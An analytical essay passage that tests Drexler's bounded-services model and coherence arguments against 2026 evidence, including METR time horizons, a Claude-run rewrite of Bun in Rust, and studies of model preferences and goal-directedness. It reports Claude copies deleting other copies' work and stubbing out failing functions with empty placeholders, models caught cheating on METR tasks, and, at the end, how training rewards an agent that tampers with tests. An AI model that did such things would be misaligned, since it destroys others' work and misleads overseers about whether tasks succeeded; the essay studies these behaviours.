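- **Competition makes agents unavoidable: not yet testable.** This is a stronger claim than Gwern's, but people need something like it if they want to argue that nobody could choose another design. Many companies still do without agents at scale, and there is no good evidence that it has cost them much. Useful agents are so new that it may just be too early to see the losses.

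Buyers want agents to take on bigger jobs, but none of this pressure has been towards long-term goals in particular. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Drexler would still have called a task of that size a service, because it ends and the customer decides what comes next.

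## Did bounded services keep pace with general agents?

Even if an agent's tasks are bounded, the rest of Drexler's model may be wrong. He also expected specialized systems to do most of the work, general ability to come from combining them, and people to decide what the work was for. These predictions can fail separately. For example, one general model could do every job and still work only on bounded tasks that people had chosen.

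### One model for many jobs

Looking back at his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler thought his abstract model fit reality quite well but admitted that he had been wrong about the technology. He had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single kind of model translated, summarized documents, answered medical questions and wrote code. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, says that Drexler neglected foundation models, general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its author had gotten the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job.

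Drexler also partly revised his case against AGI agents. He had argued that putting every ability into one agent hides complexity without removing it. By 2023 he thought language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument, because they showed how one system could have broad abilities. He wrote that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", though he still saw little value in them.

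His defence was that general models make specialization easier. A hospital can train a general model a little further on its own documents and use it only to draft discharge letters. The result is a bounded service, even though the same network could write a poem.

This defence keeps the idea of services but loses one source of safety. A general model working as a translator can book a flight if someone gives it different instructions and the right tools, whereas a program that can only translate can't, whatever its instructions. Drexler saw this problem too, and called the new situation "far from reassuring" because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous one.

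How far general models have displaced specialists depends on the field.

- **Translation.** Drexler's favourite specialized service of 2019 was by 2023 the first item on his list of jobs that one general technology can do. That doesn't prove that general models translate better than every specialist, since a small network trained only on patents may still be better at patents.
- **Protein structure.** AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It is a specialist, and a language model can help a biologist by running it for her. Drexler expected protein prediction, image generation and robot control to go on using a variety of designs.
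- **Biomedical research.** Here general and specialized systems work together. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, describes Biomni, a system from Stanford in which a language model chooses among 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

Size also shows that the specialists are separate systems. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. According to Drexler, the strongest speech recognition models in 2025 had at most about 2 billion, and the strongest robot control models had at most about 100 million.

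He also gave an economic reason to expect more specialists. The cost of training a model grows with the number of parameters, *N*, times the amount of training data. Since the best amount of data grows in proportion to *N*,

training cost ∝ *N* × *N* = *N*²

A model a tenth of the size therefore costs a hundredth as much to train.

| What the same computing budget buys | Total parameters |
| --- | --- |
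| 1 model of 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 100 models of 50 billion | 5,000 billion |
| 10,000 models of 5 billion | 50,000 billion |

The small models together have 100 times as much room for knowledge as the large one, and each is much cheaper to run.

But some of that room goes to duplicates. Suppose each 5-billion-parameter model needs 4 billion parameters for things every specialist has to know, such as grammar and arithmetic. That leaves the 10,000 models with a total of 10,000 billion for special knowledge, which is 20 times the size of the large model instead of 100 times. This is still a big advantage, but it doesn't help with a problem that is too hard for any 5-billion-parameter model. Somebody also has to collect 10,000 sets of training data. Drexler conceded that experts in a field rarely know how to train models, and that training one model on everything had "proved unexpectedly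 powerful". He expected AI assistants to help the experts build their own models.

In 2019, Drexler argued that skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, so a system gains little from learning them together. Shah disagreed, suspecting that they only look separate because human minds are limited. The success of general models gives Shah's view some support. But the gain from learning skills together may come mostly from shared basics, as Ngo had expected, rather than from Greek helping with chemistry.

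Drexler forecast that very different services "will or readily could" run on distinct systems. The evidence contradicts "will" for much of the work that people do in words or code. "Readily could" cannot yet be tested across all such work, but the good small models make it plausible. The related prediction, that methods will become more general while the best system for each task stays specialized, has held up well for proteins and robots but poorly for much of language.

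### Many copies of one model

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credited Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one independent agent. Whether Drexler deserves this credit depends on what counts as a separate service, because the services are often copies of the same model.

Suppose a company wants its flight-booking site to show prices in a new currency, and the change affects 40 places in the code. A lead agent can divide the work like this:

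1. It searches the code and lists the 40 places.
2. It writes an assignment for each place, with the file, the change to make and what to report back.
3. The scaffold starts a new copy of the model for each assignment. The copy sees the assignment and nothing else of the lead agent's work.
4. Each copy runs its own loop of actions and results, and returns a short report.
5. The lead agent reads the reports, notices that two copies have rounded prices differently, and sends one of them back.

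The copies can work at the same time, and none of them has to read the whole project. But a copy lacks any project information the lead agent didn't write down.

Models can pass subtle information to each other in ordinary language, which people can also read. A lead agent can write "avoid early flights unless her sister can drive her", and another copy of the model can understand it. Ngo had objected that connections designed by people would be too rigid for this. Drexler expects models to switch to exchanging strings of numbers from inside their networks, which can carry more information than words. People couldn't read those directly, so the switch would weaken one of his own arguments for services. Shah had warned in 2019 that services would become harder to interpret as they became better integrated.

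The best-documented large example is a rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun's creator, Sumner, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes had caused many crashes. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimated that the rewrite would take a small team a year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, programmed loops that hand tasks to copies of Claude.

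1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical pieces of Zig in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then worked out how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
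3. The workflows then translated the remaining files. At the busiest times, about 64 copies were working at once. At the end of this stage none of the new code worked.
4. The Rust compiler, which turns code into a program, reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow divided them among the copies.
5. Other workflows ran Bun's tests and handed out the failures. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Once all the tests passed on all six platforms, Sumner merged the new code into the main version.

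Early on, some copies of Claude ran commands that set aside or deleted unfinished work, including other copies' work. Later, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. When such problems arose, Sumner changed the workflow's instructions and ran it again instead of repairing the code by hand.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released, so he has a reason to describe the result favorably. But Willison (2026) checked part of his account by examining the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, and found signs that it already ran on the Rust version of Bun. The result was therefore good enough for a product with many users, though hidden faults could still appear.

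This kind of work is unusually easy to divide. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner also didn't have a single agent do the same job for comparison. The port therefore shows that bounded tasks can add up to a very large result, but not that dividing the work is better than using one agent, or that it would suit a project where nobody yet knows what the result should look like.

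### Are copies separate services?

One copy of Claude translated a file and another searched the translation for mistakes. By Drexler's definition, these are different services, because he wanted people to look at what a service does rather than how it works inside. Writing and editing are likewise different jobs, even if one person can do both.

But some of the safety Drexler expected from services depended on real differences between systems. He thought systems with different knowledge and abilities would be bad at conspiring and good at catching each other's mistakes. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots.

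A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the mistakes in a piece of code. If two reviewers miss mistakes independently, both miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Now suppose the reviewers are copies, and no copy can see 10% of the mistakes. Each copy misses a ninth of the others by chance, which again makes 20% in total. The share that both miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

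Adding more copies can't bring this below 10%, whereas with independent reviewers the share would keep falling towards zero.

Copies can still catch each other's mistakes if they see different information. In the Bun port, the reviewers saw the code changes without the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked fine but would have freed the same memory twice. The port also relied on the compiler and on tests with about a million checks, which miss different mistakes from the ones Claude misses.

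Drexler was partly right that coordinated services can produce broad abilities, since coordination works at least for tasks like the port. In 2023 he also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, which is a fair description of a lead agent. However, much of the generality was already in the model before anyone copied it. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that systems with several components have "become dominant", but the 2024 source he quotes says only that researchers increasingly get the best results from them.

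Shah predicted instead that integrated systems would gradually replace structured collections of services. Two years later he wrote that, at any time, structured systems would do the most complex tasks. Integrated systems would take over these tasks as data and computing power grew, while people found even harder ones for structured systems. He expected this to continue until AI reached about human level or a little beyond, and didn't know what would happen after that. His prediction has partly come true. A single model now does jobs that once needed several programs, but a job as large as the Bun port used dozens of copies of a model and a carefully designed process. We don't yet know whether a later model could do the port in one run.

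### How long a task can be

Drexler's services have limits on time, but he didn't say how long a bounded task could be. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that AI can handle. METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

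where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 16 hours and *b* = 1 would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate could therefore give it tasks of at most four hours, a quarter of its horizon.

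The horizon has grown very fast:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 7.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 8.1 |

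The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. They still imply that time horizons doubled at least every four and a half months on average. METR's own estimate in January was a doubling every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

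METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is only a lower bound. The tasks are tidier than most jobs because METR has to be able to score the results. METR has also caught some models cheating. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI takes. A model might finish in 40 minutes what takes a person 16 hours.

This last point matters for Shah's agent, which gets a task each morning and plans only for that day. Sixteen hours of human work is two working days, so the best models have already passed his limit if it is measured in human work, though they may still be well within it in actual time. Suppose the small team Sumner meant was four engineers who each work 220 days a year. The port then replaced 880 days of human work in 11 days, or 80 days of human work per day. An agent that plans for only one day can still do a great deal in that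 day, and the amount grows as AI gets faster. This is one reason to agree with Shah that such an agent would probably be unsafe.

Shah's planner and executor resemble the Bun port even more closely than his daily agent does. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the executor also leaves instructions for later steps. The guide Claude wrote for the port had a similar function. Because the written instructions preserved the plan, each copy could do its part and stop, without needing a goal that lasted 11 days. The long-term goal was Sumner's, and it was built into the workflows, which kept assigning tasks until the tests passed.

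A growing time horizon is therefore no evidence that models have long-term goals. It measures the length of tasks they can finish, and a 16-hour task can be as bounded as a three-minute one. But if any project that eventually ends counts as bounded, the prediction can't fail. Drexler's definition also limits resources and scope, and these limits are easier to check. The port had a clear end and scope, since the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. Its resource limits were weaker. Instructions alone didn't keep the tests from using too much memory and computing time, so Sumner had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

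The prediction that advanced AI can do its work through bounded tasks has been partly correct. Bounded tasks have become much longer and more valuable, and agents haven't needed long-term goals to do them. But developers have to enforce some of the limits from outside. Nobody has tested whether the approach works for jobs that take a person years and are harder to divide into parts than a software port.

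### Who sets the aims?

Drexler expected people to give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. The Bun port fits this well. Sumner chose the project, the language and the method, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and decided when to merge. He left the individual changes to Claude. The port added more than a million lines, too many for him to check one by one, so he checked the process and the test results.

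AI research is a more important case, because Drexler expected AI to automate it piece by piece without relying on a single self-improving agent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings and may share a bias about what counts as leading, and no outsider has confirmed the figure. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the important work Claude leads.

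OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". The announcement is also a company's judgement of its own product. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

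Both companies describe people choosing the aims while AI does a growing share of the work. But the person who formally chooses may have little influence, like Ngo's chief executive. Ngo compared that executive to a board of directors, with the AI in the role of today's chief executives. Shah replied that people have a good deal of control over chief executives, compared with what they would have over a superintelligent system with its own long-term goal.

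OpenAI's figure for interventions is the closest thing to a count of how often people change what the AI does. It suggests that people still helped with many of the longer tasks, though an intervention could be anything from suggesting a new research idea to supplying a forgotten password.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes how he would like large projects to work. Several models propose competing plans and criticize each other's. People choose a plan with advice from other models, specialized systems carry out bounded parts of it, and the results lead to new plans. The Bun port had separate roles for writing and reviewing, but one model filled them all and nobody compared competing plans. Drexler says he is exploring options rather than making predictions, so his essay sets a standard for judging such projects and isn't a forecast.

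The evidence on authority supports three verdicts:

- **AI will automate AI research piece by piece, without a single self-improving agent at the centre: borne out so far.** Both companies describe AI taking over a growing number of tasks. General models do many of these tasks, which Drexler didn't expect, but no model runs the whole process or rewrites itself as it works.
- **People will give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones: partly borne out.** People still choose the projects and priorities in these examples. The figures come from the companies themselves, and they don't show how much real judgement people exercise.
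- **Broad services will come before self-modifying AGI agents, which will add little of value: partly borne out.** The services did come first. Nobody can compare their value with that of AGI agents until such agents exist, and Dai's question about how long the gap will last is still open.

### An AI that only explains

The systems described so far all use agents, even for bounded tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a design without an agent, called Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data. Another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world, so it is a modern version of tool AI.

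Gwern's point that an AI learns some things much faster by running experiments also applies to Scientist AI, which could calculate which experiment would be most informative and have people run it. That would recover much of the advantage where experiments are slow anyway, as in many drug trials. It would help less in programming, where an agent can run hundreds of tests in the time a person takes to read one suggestion.

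Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. For example, if a booking agent tried to cancel every reservation to clear an error message, the guardrail should stop it. Scientist AI would have to recognize dangerous actions reliably and be cheap enough that companies would run it before every important step, but it wouldn't have to do the agent's job better than the agent.

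The 2025 paper describes and argues for a design but doesn't compare a working Scientist AI with leading agents, so the claim that such a system could compete with them can't be tested yet. The guardrail may be fairly tested sooner, because a developer could add one to an existing agent and measure how many harmful actions it stops and how much useful work it blocks by mistake.

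## Are capable models coherent maximizers?

The coherence arguments can matter even if each of an agent's tasks is bounded, because an agent that gets a new task every morning could still have the same preferences in all of them. Shah had objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. In 2021 Grace replied that the arguments can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely, even if they rule none out.

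She also pointed out that a system can look coherent without being coherent. Her example was an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. Some scale of value would fit even these purchases. But if the assistant internally favours both better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. As in Yudkowsky's account, the assistant or its developers may correct this, and it may also lose out to a less wasteful rival.

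Grace guessed that such repairs usually make a system more goal-directed. Someone who will give sometimes ten and sometimes fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one particular sequence of trades. A system that stops working against itself also pushes harder towards whatever it favours. Grace didn't know how strong this force was. Humans are still incoherent after having hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

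Shah replied that he accepted that the argument applied to agents that already care about simple things. He had objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to caring about anything at all, and he questioned whether GPT-3 cared about anything. He and Grace largely agreed in the end that the force could turn weak goals into strong ones and probably didn't act on systems without goals. Neither knew how strong it was for systems in between.

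Ngo thought nobody could yet say what it means for a real agent to have coherent preferences on the inside. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and doctors might use them to decide whom to treat first, but they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. He thought utility was similarly unhelpful for understanding how a mind works.

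This objection applies to any measurement of coherence, because researchers first have to decide what counts as a preference. Still, Grace's argument makes the theory easier to test. Yudkowsky's claim was about the limit of capability, whereas a force toward coherence should also affect models that haven't reached it. If that force is strong enough to matter, more capable models should generally be more coherent.

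### Do models choose consistently?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

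They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the chance of choosing it over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a kayak, a horse and $10 have average values of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, the horse over the $10 also 84% of the time, and the kayak over the $10 98% of the time. The researchers fitted the values on some pairs and tested them on others. If a model's choices run in circles, no set of values will predict them well.

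As models got larger, utility functions fit their choices steadily better, and circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer. Random choices between pairs would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximizer would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

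One result in the same paper fits the coherence prediction less well. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to sixty months. The larger the model, the more closely its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a sum falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But an agent that keeps using such a curve will reverse some of its own plans. With *k* = 1 per month, $1,000 in twelve months is worth $77 today and $1,500 in thirteen months is worth $107, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the $1,500, still a month away, is worth only $750, so the agent takes the $1,000. The researchers didn't check whether models reverse their choices like this. If they do, models become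 less coherent in this respect as they get larger.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues asked the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities hardly changed. However, they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stable answers from five leading models. The study used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

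They also report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to say that it is indifferent. This is a serious problem for claims about particular values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the model would otherwise decline to choose between the two, forcing a choice may make a slight leaning or a habit look like a firm moral view. The criticism weakens the claim about coherence less, since a coherent agent can value two things equally.

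Mazeika and colleagues knew that forced choices can hide indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They concluded that always answering "A" indicated indifference, so they averaged the answers over both orders, which made the utilities fit better.

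A poorly worded prompt can also make a consistent view look inconsistent. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, GPT-4o rarely gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem, which is to sacrifice one person to save several. When its replication removed confusing features of the prompt, all four OpenAI models it tested gave mostly utilitarian answers.

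### When models have to do the task they choose

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and start on the one they picked. In one experiment the tasks were questions, mostly from Quora. In another they came from GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers stopped each work task after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

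On the questions, more capable models had fewer circles in their choices. The correlation was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This supports the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, this time with newer models and with choices that had some consequence.

The result for work assignments is weaker. Some models strongly favoured the option in one position, either first or second, which produces circular preferences. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions was still −0.60. For work assignments it shrank to −0.25, which could easily be chance with only 13 models left.

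Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That seems right, since anyone who knew about the habit could get the model to choose any option by putting it first. But given the filtered result, most of the improvement on work assignments may come from better models no longer choosing by position, with little sign that they keep getting more coherent after that.

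The experiments also revealed preferences that developers had no obvious reason to train. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. Nearly all of them preferred abstract, reflective questions to the practical ones people had asked on Quora. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a tendency to choose something, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

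A different method gave weaker evidence of coherence. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers from a model's decisions how much more heavily it weighs one kind of mistake than another, such as a missed case over a false alarm. Wang and colleagues summarize its finding as "only moderate internal coherence".

### Do preferences motivate models?

A model's ranking of options can be perfectly consistent and still not affect what the model does when nobody asks it to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the models were very coherent by this measure.

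Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them each task was part of a competition. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low, depending on the version. Other language models judged which text was better without knowing about the prize. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

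| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize that the model ranked high | Prize that it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize | No stated cause | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a very small effect is still possible. Urging the models to try harder worked far better, which shows that they had room to improve.

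This makes it harder to infer goals from a good utility fit, but it doesn't prove that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't, and a model may have learned to do the same. One could say that such a model's goal is to maximize the quality of its work, but its measured ranking of countries or policies would tell us little about that goal. The low score for harmful causes shows that a prize can affect a model's work. That score may reflect training against helping with harm, which the researchers had in mind when they chose those causes.

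### How much of their ability do models use?

One can also give a model a goal and measure how hard it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with toy blocks. Shah was one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so it needed several to be sure of a block's height. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks would average 15 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by making full use of its measuring skill, but only averages 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its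 goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

The researchers tested each skill separately to find out what a model could do. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

None of the eight models was clearly fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

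More capable models weren't reliably more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. However, the two models that did best were among the newest, and models that scored well on one task tended to score well on others. The results exclude reasoning models because those often invented measurements instead of waiting for real ones. They therefore predate most of the agents that now work for hours on software, and those agents may do better.

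A coherent model can also get a low score. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly, so it may be balancing the height of the tower against the number of steps, and therefore using less than its full ability on the assigned goal. People make a similar trade-off when they stop comparing hotels after ten minutes.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that low ability can look like a lack of goal-directedness, the problem Everitt and colleagues tried to solve with their separate skill tests. The study altered an agent's environment and examined the network's internal activity for information about the goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced it. Under Shah's old test, the agent's ability to cope with new situations is evidence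 that it is goal-directed, although its response to false cues is evidence against this.

### Do models make the same mistakes each time?

An AI with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. An AI without a stable goal may fail differently every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by running models many times on the same task and dividing their errors into two parts:

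error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose that the correct answer is 10 and a model gives four answers:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
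| 7, 7, 7, 13 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 9 |

All three sets of answers are equally wrong by the usual measure. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first set, 100% for the second and 75% for the third.

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, questions about AI safety and real software bugs, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. For the bugs, it recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed. Variance between attempts accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

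Difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence, since harder questions need more reasoning. The researchers compared attempts at the same question and found that longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate as shorter ones. But the extra length may result from confusion more than cause it. When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

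Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

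Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The variance is halved, but its share of the error rises from 40% to 67% because the squared bias falls proportionally more.

Variance also doesn't imply that a model lacks a goal. A student who wants to pass an exam may guess differently each time she sees a question she can't answer. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased but probably has no hidden aim. The paper's evidence is most relevant to whether a model that repeats a long task will get the same result. Its wider prediction, that future AI will cause accidents more often than it pursues a wrong goal, depends on what developers reward. The researchers left out tasks with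 badly chosen rewards, where they worry that bias could dominate.

### Why the results differ

A travel assistant could score well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose it always ranks Rome above Madrid and Madrid above Lisbon, however the question is worded. Its preferences are coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' method. But when a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, it checks only two airlines although it could easily check twenty, so Everitt and colleagues would give it a low score. When the traveller makes the same request five times, it books a different flight at a different price each time, and most of its error is variance.

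The original argument was about waste, which none of these measures tests directly. A direct test would give an agent money and a series of offers, then measure how much it loses through inconsistent trades. A low rate of circular preferences suggests that it would lose little, but the models in these studies mostly made isolated choices, without facing the combined result. The gym assistant's mistake, for example, is only visible across all three purchases.

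Models' choices may also be growing more consistent because a model that has absorbed more human writing has a clearer idea of which outcomes people consider better. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text. Grace's force would instead remove inconsistencies because they are wasteful. One could try to separate the two explanations by measuring a base model's consistency before and after reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare.

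### The trend and the limit

- **Costly, visible inconsistencies will become rarer with more optimization (implied by Arbital and Yudkowsky's essay of 2017): partly borne out.** Models' choices between two options have become more consistent, and this is a real success for the prediction. It doesn't extend to everything an agent does. More capable models don't reliably put more of their ability into a task, and on hard questions larger models still give scattered answers. Nobody has shown that the improvement comes from pressure to avoid losses, which is what the theory says should cause it.
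- **People will be unable to predict any incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent (Arbital, undated, and Yudkowsky, 2017): not yet testable.** Some current models are easy to catch out, since anyone who knows that a model favours the first option can predict how it will contradict itself. But these models are far from the limit that Yudkowsky described, so they don't refute him. Position bias would be a useful thing to follow over time, because developers know about it and can measure it cheaply. If it still affected the choices of much more capable agents after costing their users money for years, it would be hard to believe in a strong force towards coherence.

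## Do agents stay within their tasks?

A model with scattered preferences can still work very hard at one assigned task. Bostrom's argument implied that a capable agent working this way would also seek resources, access and its own continued operation. Drexler expected optimization for a bounded task to remove such side interests, and one heading in his report reads "Optimization pressures sharpen task focus".

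By 2026 there were enough cases to compare the two expectations with what agents did. Saying an agent "sought" something means only that its actions and written reasoning were directed at it, whether or not the agent has anything like human wants.

### How training can reward overreach

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test or reward instead of doing the intended task. It is older than language-model agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

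Outcome-based RL can teach an agent to cheat, especially when its task is impossible. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in code it isn't allowed to change. In seven of eight attempts, it stops and reports the problem, which earns 0. In the other, it tampers with the tests and earns 1. Under GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38, so training makes cheating more likely and honest reports less likely. If the task were solvable, honest solutions would earn some of the reward too.

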